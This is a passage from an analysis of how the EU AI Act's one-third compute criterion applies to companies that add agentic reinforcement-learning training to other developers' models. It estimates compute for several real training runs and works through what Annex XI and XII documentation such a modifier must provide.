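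Generating rollouts is only partly like collecting documents. A document exists whether or not anybody trains on it, but in reinforcement learning the current version of the model must generate rollouts before the software can compute an update. After one or a few updates, the new version has to generate fresh ones. Even a rollout that the firm does not train on can affect the update. In the bug-fixing example, each attempt's weight depends on the average reward of all eight, so if the firm trains on only four, the other four still help to set the weights.

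The drafting history gives some support to this second view. In the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the cumulative figure covered activities that were part of the training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and activities "directly feeding into" it, with synthetic data generation as the example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model's answers based on people's preferences, and generating those answers is an ordinary step in the method. But this is weak evidence, because the draft had no equivalent of the narrow definition and the Commission dropped both phrases from the final text.

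Leaving generation out also makes the criterion easy to avoid. Suppose a firm generates a hundred attempts at each bug and trains only on the best one. The narrowest reading would count only the update, which is less than 3% of the computation if the attempts are equally long. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that developers will exploit such narrow accounting. They object to leaving out discarded branches of training, and they would count all the compute that goes into developing the final system, with exceptions for open resources the developer obtained for free and for work that only reduces risk.

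Under a middle position, the firm counts the compute used to generate the rollouts it trained on and ignores the rest. This gives some meaning to the word "directly" and keeps a difference between the two definitions, since only the cumulative one would then include discarded data. But this position has no particular support in the text.

The better reading of the present wording leaves generation out, mainly because the Commission wrote a rule on generated data and attached it to the other definition. But a firm whose status depends on this reading can't safely rely on it. The Commission seems to have written the narrow definition with conventional training in mind, where nearly all the computation goes into updates, and it could reasonably take a different view of a run where half or more goes into rollouts. The AI Office encourages informal contact during training, and this would be a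 good question to raise.

### From a run to a number of FLOP

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate compute and lets providers choose. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

- **C** is the compute in FLOP.
- **N** is the number of graphics processing units (GPUs) or other chips.
- **L** is how long they ran, in seconds.
- **H** is the peak theoretical performance of one chip, in FLOP per second.
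- **U** is average utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips achieved.

One of the models in the annex took 370,000 GPU-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, this comes to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

The second method starts from the model. For some dense large language models, in which every token passes through all the parameters, the Commission still accepts the April draft's approximation, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where D is the number of training tokens and P is now the total number of parameters. The Commission cites *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which derives the factor of 6 from the two passes of training. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2P FLOP. The backward pass, in which the software works out how to change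 each parameter, takes about twice as much computation, or 4P FLOP, bringing the total to 6P FLOP per token.

Generating a rollout involves no backward pass, so it takes about 2P operations per token. Tokens that the model only reads, such as test output, take the same amount, provided the software stores its intermediate results and doesn't process the whole rollout again at every turn. Training takes about 6P operations per token, or as much compute as three tokens of rollout.

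The 6PD formula leaves generation out if D covers only the tokens in the updates. The Commission's more general formula, in paragraph 131, is confusing here because it multiplies the number of *forward* passes made during training by the compute used in a *full* pass (forward and backward together). This works in pre-training, where every forward pass has a matching backward pass. In reinforcement learning, most forward passes may have no backward pass, and a firm that applied the formula literally to all of them would count each rollout token at three times the compute used to generate it.

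Two common techniques change the factor of 6. Many modifiers freeze the original parameters and train only a small set of added ones, which lets the software skip roughly half of the backward pass and reduces the compute to about 4P per token. P is still the size of the whole model, because every token passes through all of it. The other technique saves memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass, which can raise the compute actually used to about 8P per token. The Commission excludes this recomputation from the cumulative figure, which Casper and colleagues criticise as another opportunity for gaming.

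The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but a footnote equates 6PD with "non-embedding" compute, which is slightly inconsistent. Embedding parameters are the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left them out, whereas a later, equally influential scaling study included them. The tables can make up a quarter of a model with 600 million parameters, but only a few percent of one with 30 billion. The choice hardly matters for the one-third criterion as long as the firm counts parameters the same way for both models.

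### An invented example

Suppose the repair firm downloads a dense model with 30 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 20 trillion tokens. The original training compute is 6 × (30×10^9) × (20×10^12), or 3.6×10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 1.2×10^24. The firm then runs reinforcement learning with rollouts totalling 12 trillion tokens, including the tool output the model reads. It discards two thirds of these tokens and updates the model on the remaining 4 trillion.

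The update costs 6 × (30×10^9) × (4×10^12), or 7.2×10^23 FLOP. Generation costs 2 × (30×10^9) × (12×10^12), which is also 7.2×10^23.

| What the firm counts | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 7.2×10^23 | 0.20 | No |
| Updates and the rollouts used in them | 9.6×10^23 | 0.27 | No |
| Updates and all rollouts | 1.44×10^24 | 0.40 | Yes |

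The same run is well below the threshold on one reading and clearly above it on another. Because the firm and the original developer trained a model of the same size, P cancels out and the calculation shortens to:

share of original compute ≈ (T + G/3) ÷ D₀

T is the number of tokens in the updates, G the number of generated tokens the firm counts, and D₀ the number of tokens in the original training. With everything included, this gives (4 + 4) ÷ 20, or 0.40.

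If the firm counts its own rollouts, it should also count the original developer's. Suppose the 20 trillion tokens covered only pre-training, and the developer then did reinforcement learning that used as much compute as the firm's. The original compute, including all rollouts, is then 5.04×10^24 FLOP, and the firm's share falls from 0.40 to 0.29, below one third. Few outsiders can make this correction, because they would need to know how many rollouts the developer generated and discarded.

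When the firm uses the hardware formula, it should calculate the compute for generation and updates separately, then add the results. Chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so their utilisation is usually far lower than during updates. Suppose the firm uses 1,000 of the GPUs mentioned above for updates at 40% utilisation and 4,000 for generation at 10%, all for 21 days. Each group performs about 7.2×10^23 FLOP, which matches the other method. If the firm instead applies 40% to all 5,000 GPUs, it gets 3.6×10^24 FLOP and appears to have used as much compute as the original developer.

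Arithmetic precision can cause a similar error. Firms often generate rollouts at low precision because it is faster. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whether its precision is high or low. But a chip's peak performance is higher at low precision, so H has to be the peak for the format in use.

The Commission accepts any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate within 30% of the reported estimate. The April draft mentioned only a 5% tolerance for approximations. The wider margin is generous for judging whether a model is above or below 10^25 FLOP, but less helpful for a ratio, where both figures may be wrong. In the example, an estimate of 3.6×10^24 for the original is acceptable if the true figure is between 2.5×10^24 and 4.7×10^24. The firm's limit would then be between 8.4×10^23 and 1.6×10^24, a range that includes the full count of 1.44×10^24.

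If the firm's best estimate is 1.44×10^24, it can't report 1.15×10^24 on the ground that the lower figure falls within the 30% margin. The Commission also expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose would be a good format, with the purpose, calculation and result for each activity and the reasons for leaving anything out. A firm that lists its updates, used rollouts and discarded rollouts separately can quickly produce a new total if the Commission adopts a different reading.

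### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many large open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. A model might have 300 billion parameters but use only 30 billion for any one token, so its computation is close to that of a dense model with 30 billion parameters.

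The European Commission's April formula counted only active parameters, so it covered mixture-of-experts models. The final formula counts all parameters and applies only to dense models. It is correct, but mixture-of-experts models no longer have a ready-made formula. A firm can still use the general approach of counting the operations that the model performs, which for most purposes means using the number of active parameters as P in 6PD.

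It is easy to count total parameters where only active ones should be counted, and the resulting error can be very large. Suppose the original model has 300 billion parameters, of which 30 billion are active, and its developer has announced that training took 3.6×10^24 FLOP. If the repair firm uses total parameters to estimate the compute of its own updates, it gets 7.2×10^24 FLOP, twice the original compute, when the correct share is 0.20. If it uses total parameters only for the original, it gets 3.6×10^25 FLOP for the original and a share of 0.02, and wrongly concludes that the original passed 10^25 FLOP. If it uses total parameters for both, the errors cancel and the share is right, but neither compute figure can be used to check a fixed threshold.

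### Long rollouts

6PD also leaves out some of the computation a model does on long texts. A standard language model compares each token with the ones before it, which takes more computation as the text gets longer but involves no additional parameters. Kaplan and colleagues give the cost of a forward pass per token as 2P plus 2 × layers × context × width. Context is the length of the text in tokens, and width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token between layers.

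In the standard design, P is about 12 × layers × width². Dividing the second term by 2P then gives a simple result:

extra cost of context ≈ context ÷ (12 × width)

The extra compute is negligible if the model's width is much greater than a twelfth of the context length. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because they mostly worked with texts of 1,024 tokens, and a twelfth of that is about 85.

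In footnote 13 of the Guidelines, the European Commission presents this as a condition on the number of *parameters*, which must be significantly larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. That is a different quantity and a far weaker condition. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025), which works with extended-context versions of the Llama 2 models and still counts 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, gives the exact length of a "128k" context as 131,072 tokens. A twelfth of that is about 10,900. Every general-purpose model has vastly more than 10,900 parameters, so the Commission's condition can never fail in practice. But many have a width below 10,900, and for them the context costs more than the parameters do. The mistake was already in the April draft. (The footnote also refers to a footnote 16, which does not exist.)

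This matters most in agentic training, because a rollout with dozens of tool calls can easily reach tens of thousands of tokens, while developers do much of their pre-training on shorter texts. Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model has 100 layers and a width of 5,000. The extra cost, as a fraction of 6PD, is then the context length in tokens divided by 60,000. If the developer pre-trained the model on texts of 4,096 tokens, the real compute was about 7% more than 6PD. If the firm's rollouts are 60,000 tokens long, the real compute is twice 6PD.

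With both corrections, the original model took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP and the firm's updates took 1.44×10^24, a share of 0.37. The firm is now above one third on the reading most favourable to it, without counting any compute used to generate rollouts.

The correction is smaller for models that limit how far back attention reaches, so a firm should check its own model's design before using this formula. It cannot use 6PD from footnote 13 instead, because the Commission offers that only as an approximation for some models and still expects an estimate within 30%. For the model in the example, the error from using 6PD exceeds 30% once rollouts are longer than about 18,000 tokens.

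## Actual agentic training runs measured against one third

Few companies publish how many FLOP they used to train someone else's model. They are more likely to report how many GPUs they ran and for how long, how many tokens they trained on, or what share of the final model's compute was their own. An outsider can turn any of these into a rough ratio.

To convert GPU use to FLOP, the outsider has to guess what fraction of peak performance the chips reached. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, assumes 15–35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating text. The one-third criterion is easier to check when the modifier's compute is given as a share of the final model's total. A third of the original's compute is a quarter of the combined total, so a modifier exceeds the criterion if its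 share is more than 25%.

### DeepSWE: 64 GPUs for six days

In July 2025 the Agentica research team and the cloud company Together AI released DeepSWE, a coding agent that they trained from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B. This is the simplest case because they added only reinforcement learning. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes 200 training steps over six days on 64 H100 GPUs. At every step the model made eight attempts at each of 64 software problems. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the new code passed the tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.

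At full speed and 16-bit precision, those GPUs could have performed 3.3×10^22 FLOP in six days. At Epoch AI's utilization rates for reinforcement learning, they performed between 1.6×10^21 and 6.6×10^21. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 6.9×10^24 FLOP for the original model. The agentic training therefore used between 0.02% and 0.1% of the original model's training compute, and the same 64 GPUs would need more than five years to reach one third.

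The result would be the same without Alibaba's figure, because even at an impossible 100% utilisation, the run stays just below the fallback threshold of 3.33×10^22 FLOP.

The gain was still large. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public software projects, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 23% to 42%. The model also learned to check edge cases and run a project's existing tests before submitting, though the reward depended only on the final result. The score reaches 59% if other software picks the best of 16 attempts, but adding that software changes the system without changing the model.

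The developers also tried reinforcement learning on four versions of Qwen3-32B that they had first fine-tuned on transcripts from Claude models, but none had improved after 100 steps.

### INTELLECT-3: 512 GPUs for two months

Prime Intellect, which develops open models and training tools, started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model by the Chinese developer Z.ai. Prime Intellect's technical report, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), describes two stages of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The tasks included mathematics, web research and software repairs of up to 200 turns. The training, including several test runs, took two months on 512 H200 GPUs.

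If the whole cluster ran for 60 days at 5–20% of its peak, it performed between 1.3×10^23 and 5.2×10^23 FLOP. Z.ai reports 12 billion active parameters for GLM-4.5-Air and about 23 trillion training tokens for the GLM-4.5 models, so training the original model took roughly 1.7×10^24 FLOP. The ratio is therefore between 0.08 and 0.32. The upper end is barely below one third, and the hardware figures alone are not enough to determine whether the run stayed under it.

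Prime Intellect published enough about its data to narrow the range:

- **General fine-tuning:** one pass over 217 billion tokens, or about 1% of the original compute.
- **Agentic fine-tuning:** two passes over a mixture of data that the company describes as smaller. Even if the mixture included every listed dataset in full, this adds only 2%.
- **Reinforcement learning:** 4,096 rollouts per step, each with at most 65,536 tokens, at about 1,500 seconds per step. If this had filled the entire two months and every rollout had reached the limit, generation and updates together would come to about 5%.

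The total is about 8%. It leaves out discarded rollouts and the extra compute needed for long contexts, which could multiply the reinforcement-learning part several times. But the assumed running time and length are much higher than is likely, so the run was almost certainly below one third. An outsider who knew the number of steps and the average rollout length could replace this ceiling with a proper estimate.

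GPU-hours are also a poor guide to how much compute counts as training. Prime Intellect used 44 groups of eight GPUs to generate rollouts and 16 groups to update the model. The narrowest reading of training compute leaves out generation, which took almost three quarters of the GPU time. But by the token formula, generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP if the firm trains on every rollout.

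Under the fallback threshold the result would have been different, because even the lowest hardware estimate for INTELLECT-3 is four times that limit.

There is no published measure of agentic improvement to compare with the ratio. Prime Intellect compared its model with Z.ai's own finished version of GLM-4.5-Air on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and knowledge. Prime Intellect's model scored 69.3 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 61.5 for Z.ai's, and 88 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 82. None of the six benchmarks measures performance on long tasks that use tools. Rewards were still rising when the run ended, and Prime Intellect planned to continue training with more agentic tasks, so the ratio for a later version could be higher.

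### Composer: most of the compute comes from the modifier

Cursor makes a popular coding tool and announced in August 2026 that it had become part of SpaceX (Cursor, 2026). It released Composer 2, a model for long software tasks, in March 2026. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) identifies the original model as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Cursor continued pre-training Kimi K2.5 on mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, and then trained it with reinforcement learning in a close copy of Cursor's own product.

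eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that, according to Cursor vice president Lee Robinson, only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the original model and the rest came from Cursor's own training. Cursor therefore added about three times the original compute, or about nine times the one-third threshold.

The figure of three is uncertain. Dataconomy quotes Robinson as saying "compute spent on the final model", while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the same remark as a quarter of the *pre-training*. In that case the ratio would be higher, because the reinforcement learning would be additional. Synopticon Research, an anonymous website, quotes Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger as describing "a 4× scale-up" and notes that the four may or may not include the original, which would make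 the ratio three or four.

Robinson also didn't say whether the quarter refers to FLOP, GPU time or money. Cursor did much of its training at very low precision on new chips, which perform more operations per hour and per dollar than older ones. If Robinson meant time or money, the ratio in FLOP could well be higher than three, although the low utilisation of reinforcement learning would lower it.

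None of these doubts is big enough to change the result. To get from a ratio of three down to one third, Cursor would have to leave out eight ninths of its added compute. Leaving out the generation of rollouts would remove far less. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that with well-optimised software, generation should need only about a third as many GPUs as updates. That would make generation roughly a quarter of the reinforcement-learning compute, and the continued pre-training counts in full on any reading.

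The absolute figures are rougher. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, which implies 3.0×10^24 FLOP. Moonshot has said that it then trained on about 15 trillion more tokens to make K2.5, which brings the total to about 5.9×10^24 FLOP before any reinforcement learning. A third of that is 2.0×10^24. If Cursor used three times the original compute, it added about 1.8×10^25, for a new total of roughly 2.3×10^25. This is above the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, but outsiders can't rely much on the estimate because its token count comes from a blog and its multiplier from a social media post.

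### How much of it was agentic

The main text of Cursor's report doesn't give a FLOP total or show how the compute was split between the stages. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the continued pre-training was almost at "pre-training scale", and that very large-scale reinforcement learning followed. If the continued pre-training took about as much compute as Moonshot's training had, the reinforcement learning took about twice as much. This is only a guess based on a spoken remark, but it suggests that the agentic training alone would have exceeded one third.

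An earlier Cursor model, Composer 1.5, gives cleaner evidence. Cursor used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for it as for Composer 1, on the same pre-trained model, according to a summary of the announcement in Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. Digital Applied reports that the post-training used more compute than the original pre-training. If this second-hand account is accurate, the post-training compute was more than three times the one-third threshold, with no continued pre-training.

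The ratio rose again with Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in the first half of 2026. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Cursor puts its additional training and reinforcement learning at 85% of the model's total compute, so it added about 5.7 times the compute used for the original model. The chart on Cursor's *Composer* page shows Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 separately from Composer's training, so the other 15% appears to include both of Moonshot's stages.

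These ratios may be out of date soon after release. Cassano said that Cursor also trains on real user sessions and ships an updated model every few hours. Each update adds a little compute to the modification.

### What Cursor's training achieved

On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3 in Cursor's tests and Composer 2 scored 61.7. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. CursorBench tasks start from a short, vague request and typically require changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench.

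The measured gain depends on who tested Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which is 8.6 points above Cursor's own result for Kimi K2.5 but only 0.7 points above the 73.0 that Moonshot reported. CursorBench also favours Composer 2, because Cursor trained the model with the same tools it used for testing. The benchmark is a fair test of how well the product works, but a weaker test of how much the model's general capability improved.

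Cursor reports that both the model's average score and its best score over several attempts rose during training. This bears directly on capability, because reinforcement learning sometimes makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally without extending the range of tasks it can solve. Cursor also trained the model to summarise its work when it runs out of context space and continue from the summary. Cassano said that a model with a limit of 200,000 tokens could therefore continue for millions of tokens.

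Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 on Terminal-Bench, 22 points above Kimi K2.5, and 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor says the model can keep to its goal through hundreds of tool calls.

| Model | Original model | Added compute as a multiple of the original | Above one third? | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | 0.0002–0.001 | No | SWE-bench Verified: 23% to 42% |
| INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | 0.08–0.32 from hardware, probably under 0.1 from tokens | Almost certainly not | No agentic benchmark |
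| Composer 1.5 | Same as Composer 1 | Above 1, second-hand | Yes, if accurate | Terminal-Bench: 40.0 to 47.9, compared with Composer 1 |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | About 3 | Yes | Terminal-Bench: 47.3 to 61.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | About 5.7 | Yes | Terminal-Bench: 47.3 to 69.3 |

For the last two models, Cursor clearly meets the criterion for being the provider of a modified model, assuming it sells them in the EU and they are still general-purpose. Cursor might dispute that they are general-purpose. Cassano said the company cares about only one task, software engineering inside Cursor, and wants to use all of the model's capacity for it. But Cursor trained on web data as well as code, and its argument would be no stronger than the software-repair firm's.

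A high ratio is not evidence that Cursor has breached a duty. The company may have prepared all the documentation the Act requires, most of which a provider does not have to publish.

### Larger runs without a ratio

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, says in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that it used thousands of GB200 chips for SWE-1.6 and had gained access to a hundred times more compute since SWE-1.5. Both models started from the same pre-trained model, and SWE-1.6 scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of software tasks.

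That is too little information to calculate a ratio. "Thousands" could mean 2,000 chips or 9,000, and the ratio also depends on how long they ran and how much compute went into the original model. But hardware on this scale could reach the threshold quickly. Each GB200 chip can perform about 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 10% utilisation, 2,000 of them would need about 23 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, a third of the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.

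Cognition released SWE-1.7 in July 2026 and named Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 as the original model (Cognition, 2026). ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026) traces the company's progress from a first project on 32 H200 GPUs to this model. SWE-1.7 could easily be above the threshold, but without a figure for the added compute, nobody outside Cognition can tell.

The training covered more than coding. Cognition said that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns, and that Cognition had trained SWE-1.7 specifically to be more trustworthy. The compute for that training also counts towards the criterion, even though the training was meant to make the model safer.

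### Growth since the Guidelines

The Commission wrote in paragraph 67 of its July 2025 Guidelines that few modifications met the criterion. That was reasonable at the time. DeepSWE, released the same month, had a ratio of at most 0.1%, and most of the fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler described was also far below one third. The statement is probably still true as a count of modifications, since most companies that fine-tune a model use far less compute than Prime Intellect did.

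It is no longer safe to assume that agentic training uses less than one third of the original model's training compute. Composer 1's post-training used about 5% as much compute as the original model's pre-training in October 2025, assuming that Composer 1.5's post-training slightly exceeded the original pre-training and was almost all reinforcement learning. The ratio reached about 300% with Composer 2 the following March and about 570% with Composer 2.5 a few months later. These later ratios don't measure reinforcement learning alone, because Cursor changed the original model and added continued pre-training with Composer 2. But the 20-fold increase from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5 came from reinforcement learning alone, and it took Cursor from well below one third to well above it in a single release.

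The original developers are also scaling up reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in January that this had produced the major recent gains in capability and that the labs were concentrating on it. Their added training also raises the modifiers' limit, so a modifier's ratio grows only if its own training grows faster than the original developer's, as Cursor's has.

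Evidence on the trend comes mostly from a few companies' statements about their own models, and all the models above the threshold are Cursor's. That is too narrow a base for inferring an industry-wide growth rate, but it does show that a company can go from a modest fine-tune to contributing most of a model's training compute in about half a year.

A company that does most of the training itself may not remain a modifier for long. Cursor already supplies 85% of the compute, so starting from Kimi K2.5 saves it only 15%. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, and the one-third criterion will not matter for that model.

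### What an outsider would need to know

An outsider first needs the name of the original model, and companies don't always give it. Cursor left Kimi out of its launch announcement for Composer 2 and confirmed the connection after users spotted references to it. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). When Composer 1 was released, Willison (2025) noted in *Composer* that Cursor did not say which model it had started from.

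The missing information differs by company. For Composer 2 and 2.5, Cursor would have to state its added compute in FLOP, divide it between continued pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and say whether its percentages include rollouts it generated and discarded. These details are unlikely to put either model below one third, but they would show how much the agentic training contributed. Moonshot could help by publishing the compute it used after pre-training. For the SWE models, the number of chips, the length of the run and the original model's compute would be enough for a first estimate.

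Companies choose when to publish these figures, and so far they have had commercial reasons to quote a high share. Robinson cited the one-quarter figure in reply to people who said that Composer 2 was just Kimi K2.5 with some reinforcement learning. A modifier close to one third has less reason to publish its ratio, because the figure wouldn't impress customers or clearly show that the company falls outside the rules.

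## What a modifier that becomes a provider must document

Suppose the software-repair firm accepts that its training used more than a third of the original compute. Once it sells its agent in the EU, it has all four duties in Article 53(1), but only for its own modification. Paragraph 68 of the European Commission's Guidelines applies recital 109 to each duty. The technical documentation and the information for system providers cover the modification, while the copyright policy and the public training summary cover the data used in it. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the content of the documentation as "the changes made and new training data used".

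The firm can't literally add to the existing technical documentation in the way recital 109 suggests, because the original developer gives that documentation only to the authorities. If the developer released the model under a qualifying open-source licence, it may never have had to write any. The firm would then document a change to a model that has no official documentation, and paragraph 68 doesn't oblige it to document the original model. The AI Office could have a good account of the agentic training but no record of the original model's training compute, which it would need to check the one-third criterion.

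### Annex XI, item by item

Article 53(1)(a) requires technical documentation that includes the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation" (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 53* page). Annex XI sets the minimum content, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* page reproduces it in full. Section 1 applies to every provider, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A small firm might rely on that phrase to write less, but the phrase could also justify asking the firm for more, because an agent that runs commands on live computers has a higher risk profile than a chatbot of the same size.

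Point 1 is a general description of the model: its intended tasks, the kinds of system it suits, the acceptable use policy, the release date and distribution methods, the architecture and number of parameters, the input and output formats, and the licence. Agentic training changes the intended tasks and suitable systems, but usually not the architecture or number of parameters. The firm also has its own release date and licence.

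Point 2 covers development and has five items.

The **technical means of integration (a)** are the instructions, infrastructure and tools that another company needs to build the model into a system. For the repair model, they include the format of the commands it writes and the software that runs them.

**Item (b), the design and training process,** matters most for agentic training. It covers training methodologies and techniques, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the model is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". "Parameters" may mean the settings of the training run, since it can hardly mean the billions of individual weights. Those settings would include the maximum number of turns and the number of attempts at each task.

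**Data (c).** The firm has to describe the type, origin and amount of its training, testing and validation data, how it obtained and selected the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. In reinforcement learning, the amount depends heavily on whether the firm counts bugs, attempts or tokens, because there will be millions of times as many tokens as bugs. The firm should give all three counts, and say how many rollouts it discarded and why.

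**Compute (d).** The annex lists FLOP, training time and other relevant details. It doesn't settle whether generating rollouts counts as training, so the firm should report the compute for updates and generation separately. In the earlier hypothetical example, each used 7.2×10^23 FLOP.

**Energy (e).** The firm reports known or estimated consumption and can base an estimate on its compute. If its 5,000 GPUs drew an average of 700 watts each for 21 days, they used about 1,800 megawatt-hours, four fifths of it for the 4,000 GPUs that generated rollouts. The machines that ran the environment also use electricity, although they add almost nothing to the FLOP count. If the firm includes generation in its energy figure but not in its compute figure, its energy use will look oddly high for the computation reported, and an official comparing the two might ask why.

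Article 53(1)(a) requires evaluation results, but the annex lists them only in Section 2, which covers systemic-risk models. The annex sets a minimum and can't remove a requirement of the article, so the firm should include its results. For an agentic modification, an official would learn more from a test comparing how long the model can work unaided before and after the training than from most of the items above.

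### How much the firm must say about environments, rewards and tools

Annex XI does not mention reinforcement learning, environments, rewards or tool use during training, so the firm has to work out how far the general wording of item (b) covers them.

Rewards fit the documentation requirements most easily. A firm that gives a model one point for passing tests has decided what the training optimises for, and it can't describe that accurately without describing the reward. Stating only a purpose, such as being useful to software developers, isn't enough. The best guide to the expected level of detail is the *Model Documentation Form*, a template attached to the EU's voluntary code of practice. Its sample answer covers two stages of training. For the first, it names the task (predicting the next word) and the exact measure of error. For the second, it gives the kind of data (human preferences),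 the number of passes and the purpose. At that level of detail, the firm would name reinforcement learning, the kind of task and the kind of reward, but not the scoring code.

The case for documenting environments is a little weaker. They belong under "key design choices", because they determine what the model can try and therefore what it can learn. Training with the same reward on an isolated computer and on a copy of a customer's live network would produce quite different models. But the annex requires only "relevant information" about development, while it requires a "detailed description" of the model's elements. A sentence or two on each kind of environment should be enough, and the firm need not list every program it used.

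Only item (a) expressly mentions tools, and it covers what other companies need to integrate the model. These tools often overlap with those used in training, because a model trained on a command line needs one to work well. But if the firm also trained the model with a web browser and then sold it without one, item (a) would not cover the browser. The firm should instead mention the browser under the training process, because the model can still use one if someone connects it.

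Suppose the firm writes that it "used reinforcement learning on software tasks to make the model more helpful to developers". This is true, and it arguably touches each part of item (b). It would be equally true of a run in which the model answered single questions about code, so an official couldn't tell from it that the model had learned to act alone. An honest entry might read like this:

> The firm trained all parameters of the original model with reinforcement learning for 21 days. In each attempt, the model received a bug report and worked on an isolated copy of the program through a command line, without internet access, for up to 200 turns. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the program then passed tests the model had not seen, and 0 otherwise. The firm did not score intermediate steps, and the model could not ask a person for help. The firm chose this set-up because its customers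 want repairs that run overnight. In the firm's tests, the longest job the model finished reliably without help rose from 20 minutes to three hours.

The entry is invented, but it is short and would take the firm very little effort to write, because its engineers already know every fact in it. It also reveals few trade secrets, since it leaves out the tasks themselves and the techniques that kept the training stable, from which a competitor would learn more.

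A modifier must describe its fine-tuning even if its model is not a systemic-risk model. Section 2 of the annex lists "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning" for systemic-risk models only, which could be read to mean that providers of other models need not describe fine-tuning. But a modifier's documentation is supposed to be about the adaptation, and would be empty without it.

The current wording requires the firm to name the method and the reward. It covers environments and training tools only in general terms, so a firm that left them out would have a weak but arguable defence. The European Commission could remove the doubt by adding one item on training environments. This would not need new legislation, because Article 53(6) empowers the Commission to amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops.

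### What companies building on the model receive

Article 53(1)(b) serves a different audience, namely companies that want to build the model into their own products. For example, a company that wants to add the repair model to its accounting software needs to know how to connect the model and what to expect from it. The company may also have its own duties under the Act.

The minimum information listed on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page overlaps with Annex XI on intended tasks, use policy, release, architecture, formats and licence. It adds how the model interacts, or can interact, with outside hardware or software, and the maximum size of inputs and outputs, both of which are useful for agents. It also covers the type and origin of the data and how it was curated. It has no item on training methods, design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, compute or energy.

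The accounting company would therefore learn that the model can operate a command line, but it need not learn that the firm rewarded the model for finishing jobs alone. The documentation's data items might hint at this. If the firm kept only the attempts that passed the tests, that selection is a method of curation, and describing it comes close to describing the training.

The annex is only a minimum, however. Under Article 53(1)(b)(i), the information must also give system providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. If the model can work unaided for three hours but rarely stops to ask for help, even when the instructions are unclear, the firm should disclose both the capability and the limitation. It can keep the training that caused them confidential. It can also protect trade secrets under this article, but it would find it hard to justify withholding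 information that a customer needs to understand what the model does.

Limiting the documentation to the modification is awkward here, because the accounting company will run the whole model and the abilities the firm added depend on those the model already had. A document listing only the differences would be of little use to a company that has never used the original. The firm would do better to describe how the modified model behaves and say which parts of the description come from the original developer.

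Many agentic products have no such audience. The repair firm sells a finished agent, and the developers who use it are not building the model into their own systems. If no other company intends to integrate the model, the firm has nobody to give this information to, and Article 53 does not entitle the users to it. For a closed product, the technical documentation is then the only document that describes the training method.

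### The Model Documentation Form

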